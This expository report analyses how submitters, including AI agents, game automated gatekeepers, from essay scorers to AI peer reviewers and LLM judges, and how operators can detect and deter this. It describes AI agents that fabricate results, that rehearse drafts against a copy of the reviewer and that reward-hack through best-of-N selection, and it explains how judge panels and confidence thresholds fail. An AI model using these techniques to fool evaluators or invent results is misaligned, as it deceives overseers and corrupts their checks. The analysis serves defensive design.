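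The detector compares short stretches of an essay with a list of templates and with the question. It allows for small differences in wording and splits templates into pieces because candidates combine parts of several. It then counts the words that match neither a template nor the question. A classifier uses these counts to decide whether the essay relies heavily on templates. Pearson can add newly discovered templates to the list without retraining the classifier.

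Samant and colleagues trained the classifier on 213 essays and tested it on another 106. It flagged 32 of the 55 test essays that people considered heavily templated, and none of the other 51. So all the essays it flagged were templated (100% precision), and it flagged 58% of the templated essays (58% recall). Because the test included only 51 essays that should have passed, the true rate of wrongful flags could still be as high as 5.7% at 95% confidence.

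A recall of 58% offers limited protection if candidates can retake the test. If each templated essay had an independent 42% chance of escaping detection, a candidate would have an 80% chance of getting at least one past the detector in three attempts. In practice, a candidate who reuses a template might get the same result every time, depending on whether that template is on the detector's list. Candidates therefore benefit from knowing which templates still work, and online forums help them share this information.

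After the first release, detection rates declined steadily. Samant and colleagues inspected recent answers and social media, and found that candidates had switched to new templates rather than stopped using them. People posted warnings that the "algorithm had changed". When Pearson updated the detector, the detection rate jumped and then fell again.

An operator that watched only the number of flagged submissions would therefore have wrongly concluded that fewer candidates were using templates. Suppose 1,000 candidates use templates and the detector catches 58% of them. If half of them switch to templates that are not on the list, the number caught falls from 580 to 290, although all 1,000 still use templates.

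Human markers also have difficulty identifying templated answers. When two people labelled each of 4,000 answers as templated or not, they agreed on 77%. Their kappa, which is 0 for agreement by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.45. Samant and colleagues explain that a marker often trusts a template at first and becomes suspicious only after reading nearly the same words in several answers.

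Pearson's search for new templates solves this problem by comparing large numbers of answers with one another. Like the batch method of Goldwasser and colleagues, it relies on repetition. Good essays also share phrases such as "in conclusion", so Pearson's researchers then have to decide which shared passages a candidate could reasonably have written independently.

The detector may also have changed what candidates learn. Samant and colleagues report that online advisers increasingly tell candidates to address the question, write more than single words in the gaps and check their grammar. Some template users may therefore have to develop the skills the test is meant to measure. This evidence is encouraging but indirect, because it concerns advice rather than measured improvements in candidates' English.

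### Older tricks against essay scorers

Templates are a recent example of an older problem. Samant and colleagues summarise research from the 2010s on candidates who repeat text, add keywords from the topic or submit gibberish. Higgins and Heilman's 2014 paper, *Managing What We Can Measure*, was an early attempt to measure how susceptible automated scorers are to such tricks.

Padding works if a scorer uses length as a sign of quality, and adding keywords works if it uses vocabulary as a sign of relevance. Both are cases of Goodhart's law, like the unread books in the school-admissions example. The simplest forms are easy to block. Texas, for example, gives zero for mostly repeated text, although padding with varied sentences would not trigger that rule.

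The best-known gibberish comes from BABEL, a program that the writing researcher Les Perelman used to challenge e-rater, an essay scorer from the testing organisation ETS. BABEL's essays have grammatical sentences and advanced words but make no sense. In 2018, Cahill, Chodorow and Flor described a warning flag they had developed for e-rater to detect these essays. Candidates cannot run BABEL in a supervised exam, so its essays are evidence of a weakness in the scorer, not of candidates exploiting it. Memorising a template is a more practical way to exploit a similar weakness.

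### Did gaming raise scores, and did deferral catch it?

The PTE record leaves little doubt that candidates tried to game the test, and some of their tactics were based on false beliefs about the scoring system. Hughes and Clesham mention candidates who put on a British accent, speak like a robot or repeat only part of a sentence because someone told them the machine would score it higher. Such tactics can waste a candidate's effort or even lower the score.

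It is less clear how much successful gaming raised scores. Samant and colleagues attribute the spread of templates to "early successes", and Hughes and Clesham acknowledge that sophisticated templates became hard for both machines and people to identify. But neither gives the scores of template users before and after Pearson introduced the detector. Hughes and Clesham also note that the repetitive picture template does not produce particularly high-scoring answers.

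To measure the gain from a template, Pearson would have to compare a candidate's score with the score the same candidate would have got without the template. A modest score could still reflect a large gain for someone who can barely write an essay in English. Improvement between attempts doesn't measure the gain either, because candidates may learn more English in the meantime.

There is no comparable evidence that deferral caught the gaming. Before 2024, PTE already sent anomalous answers to people, but Hughes and Clesham do not say how many of these were gamed. The reported detections come from the system that looks for templates. This fits the theory, because a good template resembles answers that the model rates highly.

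Texas shows how a system could send suspicious answers to people without relying on confidence alone. People gave a score of zero to 97% to 100% of the answers flagged by its check for unfamiliar words, depending on the question. The Texas Education Agency therefore suggests that these answers may not need human review. But a memorised essay in ordinary English would pass this check, and the published results don't show how often the low-confidence route would catch one.

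### What does England's exam regulator allow?

England's exam regulator, Ofqual, does not allow AI to be the only marker of a student's work. Its rules require human judgement in marking decisions, as Williamson explains in *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for Ofqual. Ofqual also cites the risks of bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency. The same rules would also prevent AI from being the primary marker.

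This makes it uncertain how much deferral the rules could accommodate. In Texas, each student wrote three answers in a test. If the engine's decisions to defer were independent across answers, it would be the only marker of all three for about 37% of students. A person would mark at least one answer for each of the other students, but the engine would still decide the marks for any answers it did not defer. Williamson considers having people second-mark all or some answers, or only monitor the system's statistics, and leaves open how much human involvement is enough.

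The working paper also considers language models, which differ from the Texas engine in that their developers may not know exactly what data they were trained on, and they may not always give the same answer the same mark. Williamson warns that their confidence measures do not necessarily reflect accuracy, so a threshold that worked for a traditional scoring engine may not work for a language model. To justify using one, an operator needs evidence that its marks reflect the skill the exam is supposed to test, as well as agreement with human marks. The operator also has to look for side effects such as gaming.

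Ofqual does support research into using AI to check human marking. A person would mark each answer, and the model would flag marks that look wrong. Students would gain much less from fooling the model, because getting it to overlook a mistake would help them only if the marker had already given them too many points. The arrangement would protect against gaming only as long as markers judged independently and didn't routinely change their marks to match the model.

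Both this approach and deferral need enough skilled markers. Williamson lists the loss of marking expertise among the risks of reducing human marking. Texas hired roughly 15,000 markers in 2023 and almost 10,000 fewer in 2024, according to The Austin Chronicle, and saved about $9.8 million. The remaining markers must mark the difficult answers and provide the scores that the state uses to train and check the engine.

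## What changes when AI agents submit and language models review?

AI agents can write many drafts cheaply, test them privately against a copy of the reviewer and submit only the one that scores best. In experiments, rewriting research papers for an AI reviewer raised their scores modestly. Picking the best of many drafts should raise scores further, but much of that gain comes from the reviewer's mistakes rather than better work.

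Most of the evidence comes from academic peer review. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) had language models rewrite papers for about $0.25 each. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that a detailed AI review costs less than $1. At those prices, rewriting and reviewing 100 drafts would cost at most about $125.

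A cap on resubmissions does not prevent this rehearsing, because the operator never sees the 99 discarded drafts. Rehearsing is easy if the gatekeeper is a widely available language model with instructions that a submitter can guess. A cap also requires the operator to recognise the submitter, and whoever runs an agent may be able to open a new account for each attempt. A rejection carries almost no penalty for a new account, which has no reputation to lose.

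Making drafts easier to produce also increases the number of submissions. The blog post *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (Jessica, 2026) mentions reports that one language-technology conference cycle grew from about 10,000 submissions to more than 17,000. A machine-learning journal that used to receive 500 papers every 60 days now gets that many in 19 days.

### Ten rounds of revising for an AI reviewer

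In *Review Arcade*, Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026) tested how far automated editing can raise an AI reviewer's scores. They used 984 papers submitted to a language-technology review system in 2024 and 2025, about a third of which were rejected. The model Qwen3.6-35B reviewed each paper and gave it an overall score from 1 to 5 in half-point steps. The same model then edited the paper in response to the review, and the cycle ran ten times.

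The editor worked under three sets of instructions. One allowed only cosmetic edits, the default neither encouraged nor prohibited deeper changes, and the third allowed anything that might help, including made-up results. For comparison, the model also reviewed the unedited papers ten times.

| Instructions to the editor | Score fell | Score unchanged | Score rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 28% | 45% | 27% |
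| Default | 25% | 44% | 31% |
| Fabrication allowed | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| Cosmetic edits only | 22% | 42% | 36% |

Cosmetic editing raised the scores of 36% of papers, but 27% of scores rose without any editing. The average gain was small, about a fifth of a standard deviation. It was larger for papers that people had rejected, where 42% of scores rose and 19% fell. A gatekeeper's operator should worry most about these papers.

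Permission to fabricate helped less. The average gain across all papers did not meet Hatzel and colleagues' strict threshold for significance, although the gain for rejected papers did. The editor rarely invented evidence even when allowed, and mostly added material about methods. Hatzel and colleagues suggest that the model's safety training discouraged it from fabricating, or that the additions introduced inconsistencies that the next review penalised. A model without that training might gain more, so the result is weak evidence that fabrication doesn't work.

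Some of the edits may have improved the text, since the cosmetic editor often clarified or reorganised it, and human reviewers didn't compare the versions. The experiment also used one model as both editor and reviewer, so it doesn't show whether the gains would carry over to a different reviewer.

The scores were unstable. Across four models that each reviewed every paper three times, the three scores were not all identical for 40.5% of papers. For 22.1%, the highest and lowest scores were more than half a point apart. An operator could easily miss this, because average agreement with human scores hardly changed from run to run.

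Because a language model's reviews of the same paper can vary, submitters can benefit from resubmitting a paper unchanged. Jessica points out that this also makes careless work more attractive, since a sloppy paper might be accepted by chance. An operator can reduce the problem by averaging several reviews.

### Larger gains in other experiments

Baumann and colleagues found a larger effect from a single rewrite. They had a language model rewrite 60 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, using each paper's full source and an AI review. Across 24 combinations of instructions, rewriting models and reviewing models, the average score rose by 0.45 points on a 1-to-10 scale.

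The instructions may explain part of the difference. Hatzel and colleagues based their default instructions on those of Baumann and colleagues but removed parts that could lead to deeper changes, and found no significant gain. Baumann and colleagues report that their rewrites mostly changed style. The more substantive edits were mainly invented interpretations that the papers' experiments did not support.

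The gains also carried over between models. Rewrites by OpenAI's GPT models raised scores from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, although GPT reviewers tended to give larger increases. A submitter who doesn't know which model the gatekeeper uses can therefore still benefit from testing drafts on a different one.

In a simulation in *LLM-REVAL* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025), an AI agent wrote 100 papers on the same topics as 100 real ICLR submissions, and three AI reviewers accepted papers with an average score of at least 6 out of 10. To save money, the agent predicted its experimental results instead of running the experiments. The reviewers still accepted 56% to 71% of its papers, compared with 47% to 49% of the human-written papers.

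A human reading the same file might also have missed that the results were invented. But when people compared the 15 pairs in which the AI reviewers most favoured the AI-written paper, they preferred the human-written paper in 57% of judgements and the AI-written one in 33%. Because these were the most extreme pairs, people and AI reviewers probably disagree less on typical ones.

Polishing brought human-written papers closer to the threshold. When a model reworded 40% of the text without changing the reported results, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94. Revising papers in response to AI reviews also raised scores, but some of that gain reflected real improvements. Annotators found that the revisions fixed 81 of the 174 problems that could be fixed by changing the text.

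In the largest live trial, a pilot described by Biswas and colleagues, an AI system reviewed all 22,977 papers in the main track of the AAAI-26 conference in less than a day. Authors had little reason to game the system, because its reviews contained no scores or recommendations and it replaced no human reviewers. Some people surveyed still worried that authors would start writing to suit the AI's preferences.

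Biswas and colleagues also tested the system on 783 errors that a language model had planted in published papers. It found 64% of them, compared with 43% for a single prompt. The errors it missed matter more when submitters can run a similar review themselves, because an agent with many flawed submissions could check them all and send only those whose flaws the review missed.

These four studies show that scores can rise without the work getting better. None of them tests a deferral threshold, so they don't show how many bad submissions would score high enough to avoid human review.

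### Picking the best of many drafts

Suppose a submitter writes N drafts and sends the one with the highest score from a learned grader, meaning a model trained or instructed to score quality. Each score is the draft's real quality plus the grader's error. If quality and error are independent and follow bell curves with variances a and b, the average error in the winning draft's score is

b / √(a + b) × M, where M ≤ √(2 log N).

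M is the average maximum of N draws from a standard bell curve. It approaches √(2 log N) as N grows (*From Curiosity to Caution*, 2026). It is about 1.5 for 10 drafts, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000.

Drafts of the same submission usually differ more in wording than in substance, so the grader's errors may vary more than quality does. With a = 1 and b = 4, the winning draft compares with an average one as follows:

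| Drafts ranked | Gain in score | Gain in quality | Gain from error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.44 | 0.69 | 2.75 |
| 100 | 5.61 | 1.12 | 4.49 |
| 1,000 | 7.25 | 1.45 | 5.80 |

If the approval threshold is five points above the average draft's score, the highest-scoring of 100 drafts will usually pass, though its quality is only about one point above average. Error accounts for four-fifths of the gain in score regardless of the number of drafts, but the amount of error grows as more drafts are generated.

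*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves a similar limit for a wider range of cases. If the grader's errors have a spread no worse than a bell curve with variance v, picking the highest-scoring of N drafts inflates its score by at most √(2v log N) on average, apart from any constant bias. The limit still holds when each draft responds to earlier scores, but only if the errors meet the same condition given everything the submitter has learned. An agent that discovers a weakness and keeps exploiting it would break that condition.

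Picking from more drafts can also make the chosen draft worse. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes four possible patterns in real quality as selection gets stronger: it rises throughout, rises then falls, falls then rises, or falls from the start. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) explains such patterns by comparing the highest scores among right answers with the highest scores among wrong ones.

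For example, suppose half of all drafts are right. The right drafts' scores average 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and the wrong drafts' scores average 0 with a standard deviation of 2. Of the drafts that score above 1, 62% are right. Above 2, half are right, and above 4, only 6% are. Raising the threshold would then increase selective risk, even though right drafts score higher on average. An operator can check for this by separately measuring the error rate among the highest-scoring drafts. *Whether or Where?* (2026) treats poor calibration among the top-ranked answers as a warning sign.

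Much of this research assumes that the person choosing the draft wants a good one. A developer who picks the best of a model's answers can stop sampling early or choose more cautiously, but a submitter who only wants approval has no reason to stop, because a draft approved by mistake serves them just as well.

Rehearsing on an imperfect copy of the gatekeeper is less effective than rehearsing on the gatekeeper itself. If the copy's and the gatekeeper's scores for drafts of the same submission correlate at 0.5, only half of the gain carries over, measured in standard deviations. The draft that scores best out of 100 on the copy then does about as well with the gatekeeper as the best of six tested on the gatekeeper directly. Baumann and colleagues found that, across different papers, AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other and at 0.15 with human scores. The correlation across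 drafts of one paper may be different.

### Do more judges help?

An operator can make the grader harder to exploit by averaging several models' scores. If J judges have errors with the same variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is

σ² × (1/J + ρ × (J − 1)/J).

A panel of J judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ has the same variance as J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine language models, which made the panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges at that correlation could never raise this number above about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on the same 51 items (5.1%), while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

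If the errors in scores were correlated to the same degree, the nine-judge panel would cut a submitter's gain from those errors by about a third. A submitter whose drafts differed in score only because of the judges' errors could offset this by ranking about 50 drafts instead of 10.

Afrin and Shihab tested panels of judges on school-level mathematics problems. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and the panel picked the one with the highest score. Averaging five judges' scores inflated the winning score less than relying on one judge, and it led to slightly more right answers. In the final test, choosing by the five-judge average gave a right answer for 10% of the problems, although 37% had at least one among the 32 candidates.

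They also tried penalising answers on which the judges disagreed. The panel then picked a right answer for 10.8% of the problems, which is not a reliable improvement on 10%. None of the more complicated ways of combining the scores clearly picked more right answers than the plain average. The test used a weak model that solved 3% of the problems on a single try, so stronger models might give different results.

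More fundamentally, disagreement offers limited protection because all the judges can make the same error. If five judges all give a bad submission 9 out of 10, their scores look exactly the same as if the submission deserved a 9. Afrin and Shihab prove that an operator cannot detect a shared error from the judges' scores alone. The operator needs outside evidence, such as a test that the submission must pass or a careful human review.

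### When submitter and reviewer are the same model

A submitter that uses the same model as the gatekeeper can test drafts on an almost exact copy of the gatekeeper before submitting. Even if the submitter doesn't do this, the gatekeeper may miss flaws that the submitter's model missed when it wrote the submission.

In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models answered questions about medical images, and each then judged all the wrong answers without knowing which model had written them. The paper reports that models were especially likely to accept their own mistakes, even after adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's mistakes were. It gives shared blind spots and answer style as possible reasons.

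*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) finds that models fail to correct mistakes in their own output that they can correct when the same mistakes come from outside. The rate of this blind spot averaged 64.5% across the models tested and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. It may affect an agent checking its own work before submission more than a gatekeeper, which receives the submission as outside text.

Using another model as the reviewer helps somewhat. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), the problems found in two separate reviews overlapped by 52% when the same model did both reviews and by 37% to 46% when different models did them. The paper also cites *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which found that on one leaderboard, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. More accurate models had more similar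 errors, so the overlap may grow as submitters and operators move to better models.

A case deferred to a person may still be reviewed by a language model. Baumann and colleagues cite an analysis that classified 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026 as AI-generated. That machine-learning conference allowed reviewers to use language models, but ICML 2026, another one, found that about 1% of its reviews broke a ban on AI use that the reviewers had accepted. If busy reviewers pass deferred cases to a language model, a submission written to fool the gatekeeper may fool that model too, while the operator's records show a human decision.

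### How reliable is a language model's confidence?

In 2026, language models were often less confident when they were wrong, but their confidence estimates were unreliable as probabilities. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) reports that a leading model estimated its chance of solving each of 87 open mathematics problems at 62% on average, but solved only 10% of them.

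The estimates were still somewhat informative. In 71% of pairs of one solved and one unsolved problem, the model gave the solved problem the higher estimate. This measure, called AUROC, is 50% for random guessing and 100% for a perfect ranking. An operator can still use overconfident scores that rank cases well by setting the threshold from observed errors, as in Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure.

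*ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and that newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones. Two models beat the human tester on the benchmark's measure of how well confidence matched the answers.

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports perhaps the closest test of a deferral threshold. JEV is a cheap model that chooses between two answers and gives a probability for its choice. If that probability was below 0.9, a threshold fixed in advance, the case went to a stronger model, GPT-6, rather than to a person. Of 1,610 pairs of answers, 31.5% went to GPT-6, including 85% of those JEV got wrong. The combined system was right 93.4% of the time, compared with 92.5% for GPT-6 alone.

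JEV's confidence was much less reliable when the wrong answer was written more elaborately than the right one. Among verdicts with a confidence of at least 0.9, the error rate was 1.5% when the right answer was the more elaborate one and 7.9% when the wrong one was. On the pairs with the more elaborate wrong answers, a stricter threshold helped, but left JEV with few cases to decide:

| Threshold | Cases JEV decided | Errors among those cases |
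|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 48% | 7.9% |
| 0.95 | 38% | 5.4% |
| 0.99 | 24% | 1.4% |

These answers came from a fixed test set, so nobody had revised them against JEV's scores. A submitter who could see the scores would keep revising a bad answer until it passed 0.99, and the error rate in the last row would no longer hold.

The right threshold also depended on the type of case. JEV could decide every case in one set of ordinary comparisons and stay within half a percentage point of GPT-6's accuracy, but it had to defer 90% of cases in a harder set to do the same. When Li, Miao and colleagues used 100 labelled cases from each of two new sets to choose separate thresholds, the system matched GPT-6's accuracy but deferred 74% of cases.

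For some tasks, no confidence threshold would have helped. JEV and two GPT models judged whether 200 general answers contained made-up claims, with no reference text to check against. They agreed with human labels only 54% to 56% of the time, yet their average confidence was between 91% and 96%. JEV's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right verdicts from its wrong ones.

The models also differed in what share of their mistakes a confidence threshold could catch. On the harder set, 12% of JEV's errors had a confidence of at least 0.9, compared with 25% of GPT-6's and 68% of those made by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Passing doubtful cases to a stronger model would also leave some errors uncorrected, since GPT-6 got 15 of the 75 cases that JEV missed on that set wrong too.

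Researchers have also designed language-model judges with a stated error limit. The system in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) searches the web when it is unsure and flags the case for human review if it is still unsure. The experiments did not include the human review.

Some of these guarantees assume that risk falls as confidence rises. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) warns that this assumption can fail on new data, and proposes training a separate confidence score to make it hold more often. According to *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026), the assumption also fails as the judge chooses among more candidates. An agent that selects drafts for high confidence makes the assumption even less likely to hold, because the drafts it sends are the most likely to have gained that confidence by error.

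## How can the operator detect gaming and make it unprofitable?

An operator can detect a wave of gaming by having people review a small random sample of automatic approvals. To deter gaming, the operator must either penalize submitters who are caught or review so many approvals that automation saves almost no work. However, an AI agent with a disposable account has little to lose from a penalty.

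### What deferral leaves unlabelled

In the running example, once 300 bad submissions cross the threshold, the bad share of the reviewers' queue falls from 32% to 25%. Reviewers see none of the 7,300 approvals. An operator that retrained its model on the queue alone might conclude that submissions had improved and approve more of them.

Gangrade and colleagues' method abstains at random to get more labels, but only when its candidate rules disagree. An operator whose gatekeeper has a single model can't check for such disagreement, so they have to sample the confident approvals too.

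### What a random audit finds

Suppose the operator sends a random 10% of approvals to reviewers, the same share as in the Texas exams. At the old error rate of 0.5%, 730 audits would find about 4 bad submissions; after the gaming, they would find about 34. Even with 100 audits, an alarm set to go off at three or more bad approvals would detect the change 84% of the time. At the old error rate, it would go off falsely only 1.4% of the time.

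Showing that the gatekeeper is safe takes more audits. If the true error rate were 0.5%, the chance of finding no bad approvals in n audits would be 0.995ⁿ, which drops below 5% at n = 598. About 600 audits without a bad approval therefore show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.5%. But a single bad approval fails the test, so a gatekeeper with a true rate of 0.25% would fail it 78% of the time.

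A limit of 1% is only slightly easier to meet. With 730 audits, the operator can be 95% confident that the true rate of bad approvals is below 1% only if it finds at most two. If the true rate is 0.5%, it will find two or fewer 29% of the time. To meet the limit nine times out of ten at that rate, it would need roughly 2,500 audits. It could combine audits from several weeks, but that works only if submitters did not change their behaviour during those weeks.

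At 20 minutes each, 730 audits require six full-time reviewers in addition to those who handle the queue. Auditors must be more careful than ordinary reviewers. If they wrongly fail 1% of good submissions, a true error rate of 0.5% looks like 1.5%, so a second person should check each failure.

Submitters must not be able to predict which approvals the operator will audit. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) includes randomised checks in its proposed method for managing long-lived AI agents, because a gaming agent can avoid predictable checks entirely. An operator that audited only new accounts, for example, would miss gaming by older ones.

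### When does gaming stop paying?

Suppose approval is worth g to the submitter, gaming costs k, and the operator audits a share a of approvals before they take effect. A submitter who gets caught loses the approval and pays a penalty F. If audits catch every gamed submission, the average profit from gaming is

(1 − a) · g − a · F − k.

If a bad submission is worth nothing without gaming, then gaming does not pay when this profit is zero or less, which means

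a ≥ (g − k) / (g + F).

With g = 1,000 and k = 50, the required audit rates are:

| Penalty | Audit rate if audits catch all gaming | Audits per 7,000 approvals | Audit rate if audits catch half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 6,650 | Impossible |
| 1,000 | 47.5% | 3,325 | 95% |
| 9,000 | 9.5% | 665 | 19% |
| 99,000 | 0.95% | 67 | 1.9% |

Without a penalty, the audits and the 3,000 deferrals add up to 9,650 reviews for 10,000 submissions, so the gatekeeper saves almost no review work. If an audit catches gaming only with probability d, the operator has to divide the required audit rate by d. If reviewers miss 5% of bad submissions, the rate required without a penalty rises from 95% to 100%.

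If the operator audits after an approval has taken effect and cannot undo it, as with the bank's random checks of loan documents, a caught submitter keeps g. The required audit rate is then (g − k)/F, which is 10.6% with a penalty of 9,000. Without a penalty, no audit rate makes gaming unprofitable.

The cost of gaming per submission can also fall when a trick is reused. If an AI agent spends 50 to discover a trick and uses it on 100 submissions, the cost is 0.5 per submission, and the no-penalty audit rate rises from 95% to 99.95%.

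*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) derives a condition of the same form for classifiers whose operators can verify applicants' claims. In its model, applicants can also improve. If making the submission good costs 400, gaming saves only 350, and the required rate falls to 3.5% with a penalty of 9,000 or 35% with none. An operator can therefore deter gaming partly by making honest work easier, for instance by explaining what a good submission needs.

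In one example, earning a credential costs an applicant 0.6 of the value of approval, while misreporting assets costs 0.2. An applicant who is caught misreporting also loses the approval and pays a penalty equal to its value. With a 5% chance of detection, the expected cost of misreporting is 0.3, so the applicant misreports. Raising the chance to 40% raises that cost to 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential instead.

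### Who pays the penalties?

Penalties can also fall on honest submitters. Suppose deterrence works perfectly, so nobody games the system and only the original 35 bad submissions get through. If the operator audits 10% of approvals, auditors will find three or four of these. If they also wrongly fail 1% of the good submissions they audit, they will fail about seven more. The operator would then penalise about ten submitters a week, none of whom had gamed the system. A large penalty therefore requires proof of gaming, such as a forged document or copied template text, rather than just a bad submission.

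Submitters respond only to the probability of detection multiplied by the penalty, so an operator could run fewer audits by raising the penalty. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that an operator that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations prefers severe penalties with few audits, while a planner who counts that harm prefers mild penalties with many audits. Because audits sometimes accuse honest people, the best audit rate in their model is the lowest one that deters gaming, and auditing more than that makes the outcome worse.

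In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested whether the effect of audits depends only on the audit rate times the size of the fine. They trained small language models to please an automated grader and had stronger graders audit a random share of the answers. An audited answer got the stronger graders' score, minus a fine if the first grader had overrated it by too much. They varied the audit rate and the fine but kept their product constant. With audits of 2% and a very large fine, judges preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's 67.2% of the time, barely more than the 66.6% without audits. With audits of 20% and a fine a tenth as large, the figure was 71.4%.

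Frequent, mild audits worked better than rare, severe ones. Part of this advantage is specific to training, where a few enormous fines made the signal erratic. The models had only 1 to 2 billion parameters, so larger ones may respond differently.

### Submitters who cannot be punished

An operator cannot collect a penalty from a submitter it cannot identify. It can demand a deposit in advance, but a deposit of 1,000 still requires an audit rate of 47.5%, and deposits tie up honest submitters' money. Losing an established account can also serve as a penalty, if a good record takes effort to build and brings faster approval.

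A penalty that covers a submitter's whole history makes each audit more effective. *ReplayAudit* (2026), a method for checking outsourced training of language models, calculates how large the loss from detection must be relative to the gain from cheating. If the auditor checks 10 of 200 records, a single false record has a 5% chance of detection, so the loss must be more than 19 times the gain. With ten false records, the chance of finding at least one is 41%, and a loss of 1.45 times the gain is enough. But a submitter who opens a new account for each submission never builds a history to penalize.

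Some AI agents may not respond to penalties. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) simulated a town of AI agents that could commit crimes such as theft and arson. In one of its studies, a single agent received 54 of the 57 sanctions, and the median time from a sanction to the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time. But rules that blocked crimes before they took effect stopped all 341 attempts in 18 runs.

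The town used only one family of models, and its main offender was following its prompt. Two of the three researchers also designed the blocking system's protocol. Still, the contrast with the models Wang and colleagues trained makes sense, because their fines changed the models, while a sanction on an agent that runs on a fixed model changes only the information it acts on. The person or company behind the agent may respond to a penalty, but the operator has to know who that is to impose one.

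The operator can reduce the gain from gaming for submitters it cannot punish. With no penalty, the required audit rate is 1 − k/g, where k is the cost of gaming and g is the gain. If automatic approvals for new accounts are worth at most 100, the rate falls from 95% to 50%. If they are worth at most 50, the cost of gaming, no audits are needed. Larger submissions from new accounts would have to go to a person or pass a check the submitter cannot influence.

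### Which approvals should the operator audit?

Economists study this question as costly verification, which *Information Design in Allocation with Costly Verification* (2022) traces to a 1979 paper by Townsend on debt contracts. *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification* (Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik, 2020) applies it to an agency that scores people partly on self-reported information. The agency gives a benefit to anyone whose score exceeds a threshold. It can audit only a limited number of people, and anyone caught lying loses the benefit and pays a fine.

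The best policy is provably to audit everyone who could have gained by lying with the same probability. The exception is a report that cannot be true, which always gets an audit. If some lies had a lower audit rate than others, people would tell those lies. The policy also avoids auditing people who had no reason to lie. If independent records show that 4,000 of the 7,300 approved submissions would have passed anyway, 730 audits cover 22% of the other submissions instead of 10% of all 7,300. The penalty needed to deter gaming then falls from 8,500 to about 3,300. But working out who could have gained can be computationally hard.

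Equal audit rates are best in that model because every benefit has the same value and lying has no other cost. If approvals differ in value, the audit rates should differ too. With the same penalty of 9,000 and gaming cost of 50, an approval worth 1,000 requires an audit rate of 9.5%, while one worth 10,000 requires 52%. If submitters can cheat in several ways, auditing only one of them shifts the gaming to another.

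Submitters also differ in what they lose if they are caught. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that an operator with a single audit rate should usually deter those with the most to lose and tolerate gaming by the rest. That may maximise the operator's profit, but it can exceed a safety limit. If half of the 300 gamed submissions come from disposable accounts and continue, 185 of 7,150 approvals are bad before any audits, which is a selective risk of 2.6%.

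### Will the operator keep auditing?

All these calculations assume that submitters believe the operator will keep its announced audit rate. But if the audits work, they find no gaming, and the operator is tempted to stop paying for them. *Costly Verification in Collective Decisions* (2019) notes this problem in its model, where the decision-maker has to commit to paying for checks that never catch anyone lying.

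*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a game without such a commitment, in which one model solves tasks and another audits it. Suppose an audit lowers the auditor's payoff by 5 and catching a bad answer raises it by 100. The auditor then gains from auditing only if more than 5% of answers are bad, and the solver gains from cheating only if audits are rare enough. In equilibrium, 5% of answers are bad. A heavier penalty for the solver lowers the equilibrium audit rate but does not change the share of bad answers.

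In contrast, *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) proves that heavier penalties and cheaper audits never make the operator worse off, even if submitters coordinate on the response that hurts the operator most. The results differ because the operator in this model commits to its audit rates in advance. The paper also finds that, under certain assumptions, the operator gains nothing by adjusting those rates to the reports it receives. An operator could make its commitment believable by giving audits a separate budget and publishing the number it carries out.

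### Retraining on what submitters send now

Audits also give the operator labeled submissions that resemble approved ones, which it can use to retrain its model. Submitters then respond to the new model, which changes the data again. *Performative Prediction* (2020), which introduced the theory of such feedback, calls a model stable if it is still the best one for the data that result from using it, so retraining would leave it unchanged.

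Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, restate the main condition for reaching a stable model as

ρ = ε · β / γ < 1.

Here ε measures how far the data move when the model changes, γ is the minimum curvature of the training loss, and β is the fastest its slope can change. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most ρ. Ten rounds reduce the distance to a thousandth of its initial value when ρ = 0.5, but reducing it to a hundredth takes 44 rounds when ρ = 0.9.

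If submitters respond more strongly or in jumps, retraining can cycle without settling. Suppose the school that counts books in applicants' homes retrains its model every year. When books count, parents buy them, and books predict nothing in the next year's data. The school then drops books from the model, parents stop buying them, and books become informative again. Farina and Perdomo recall a mathematical example in which the model alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

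One remedy is to retrain on all past data instead of only the latest batch. In that example, the model then moves through 0, 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5 and 0.6, and the swings die out. More generally, Farina and Perdomo prove that choosing at random among the models from a suitable learning method is stable no matter how the population responds. But stability only means no other single model would have done better on the same data, so the selective risk could still be well above the operator's limit.

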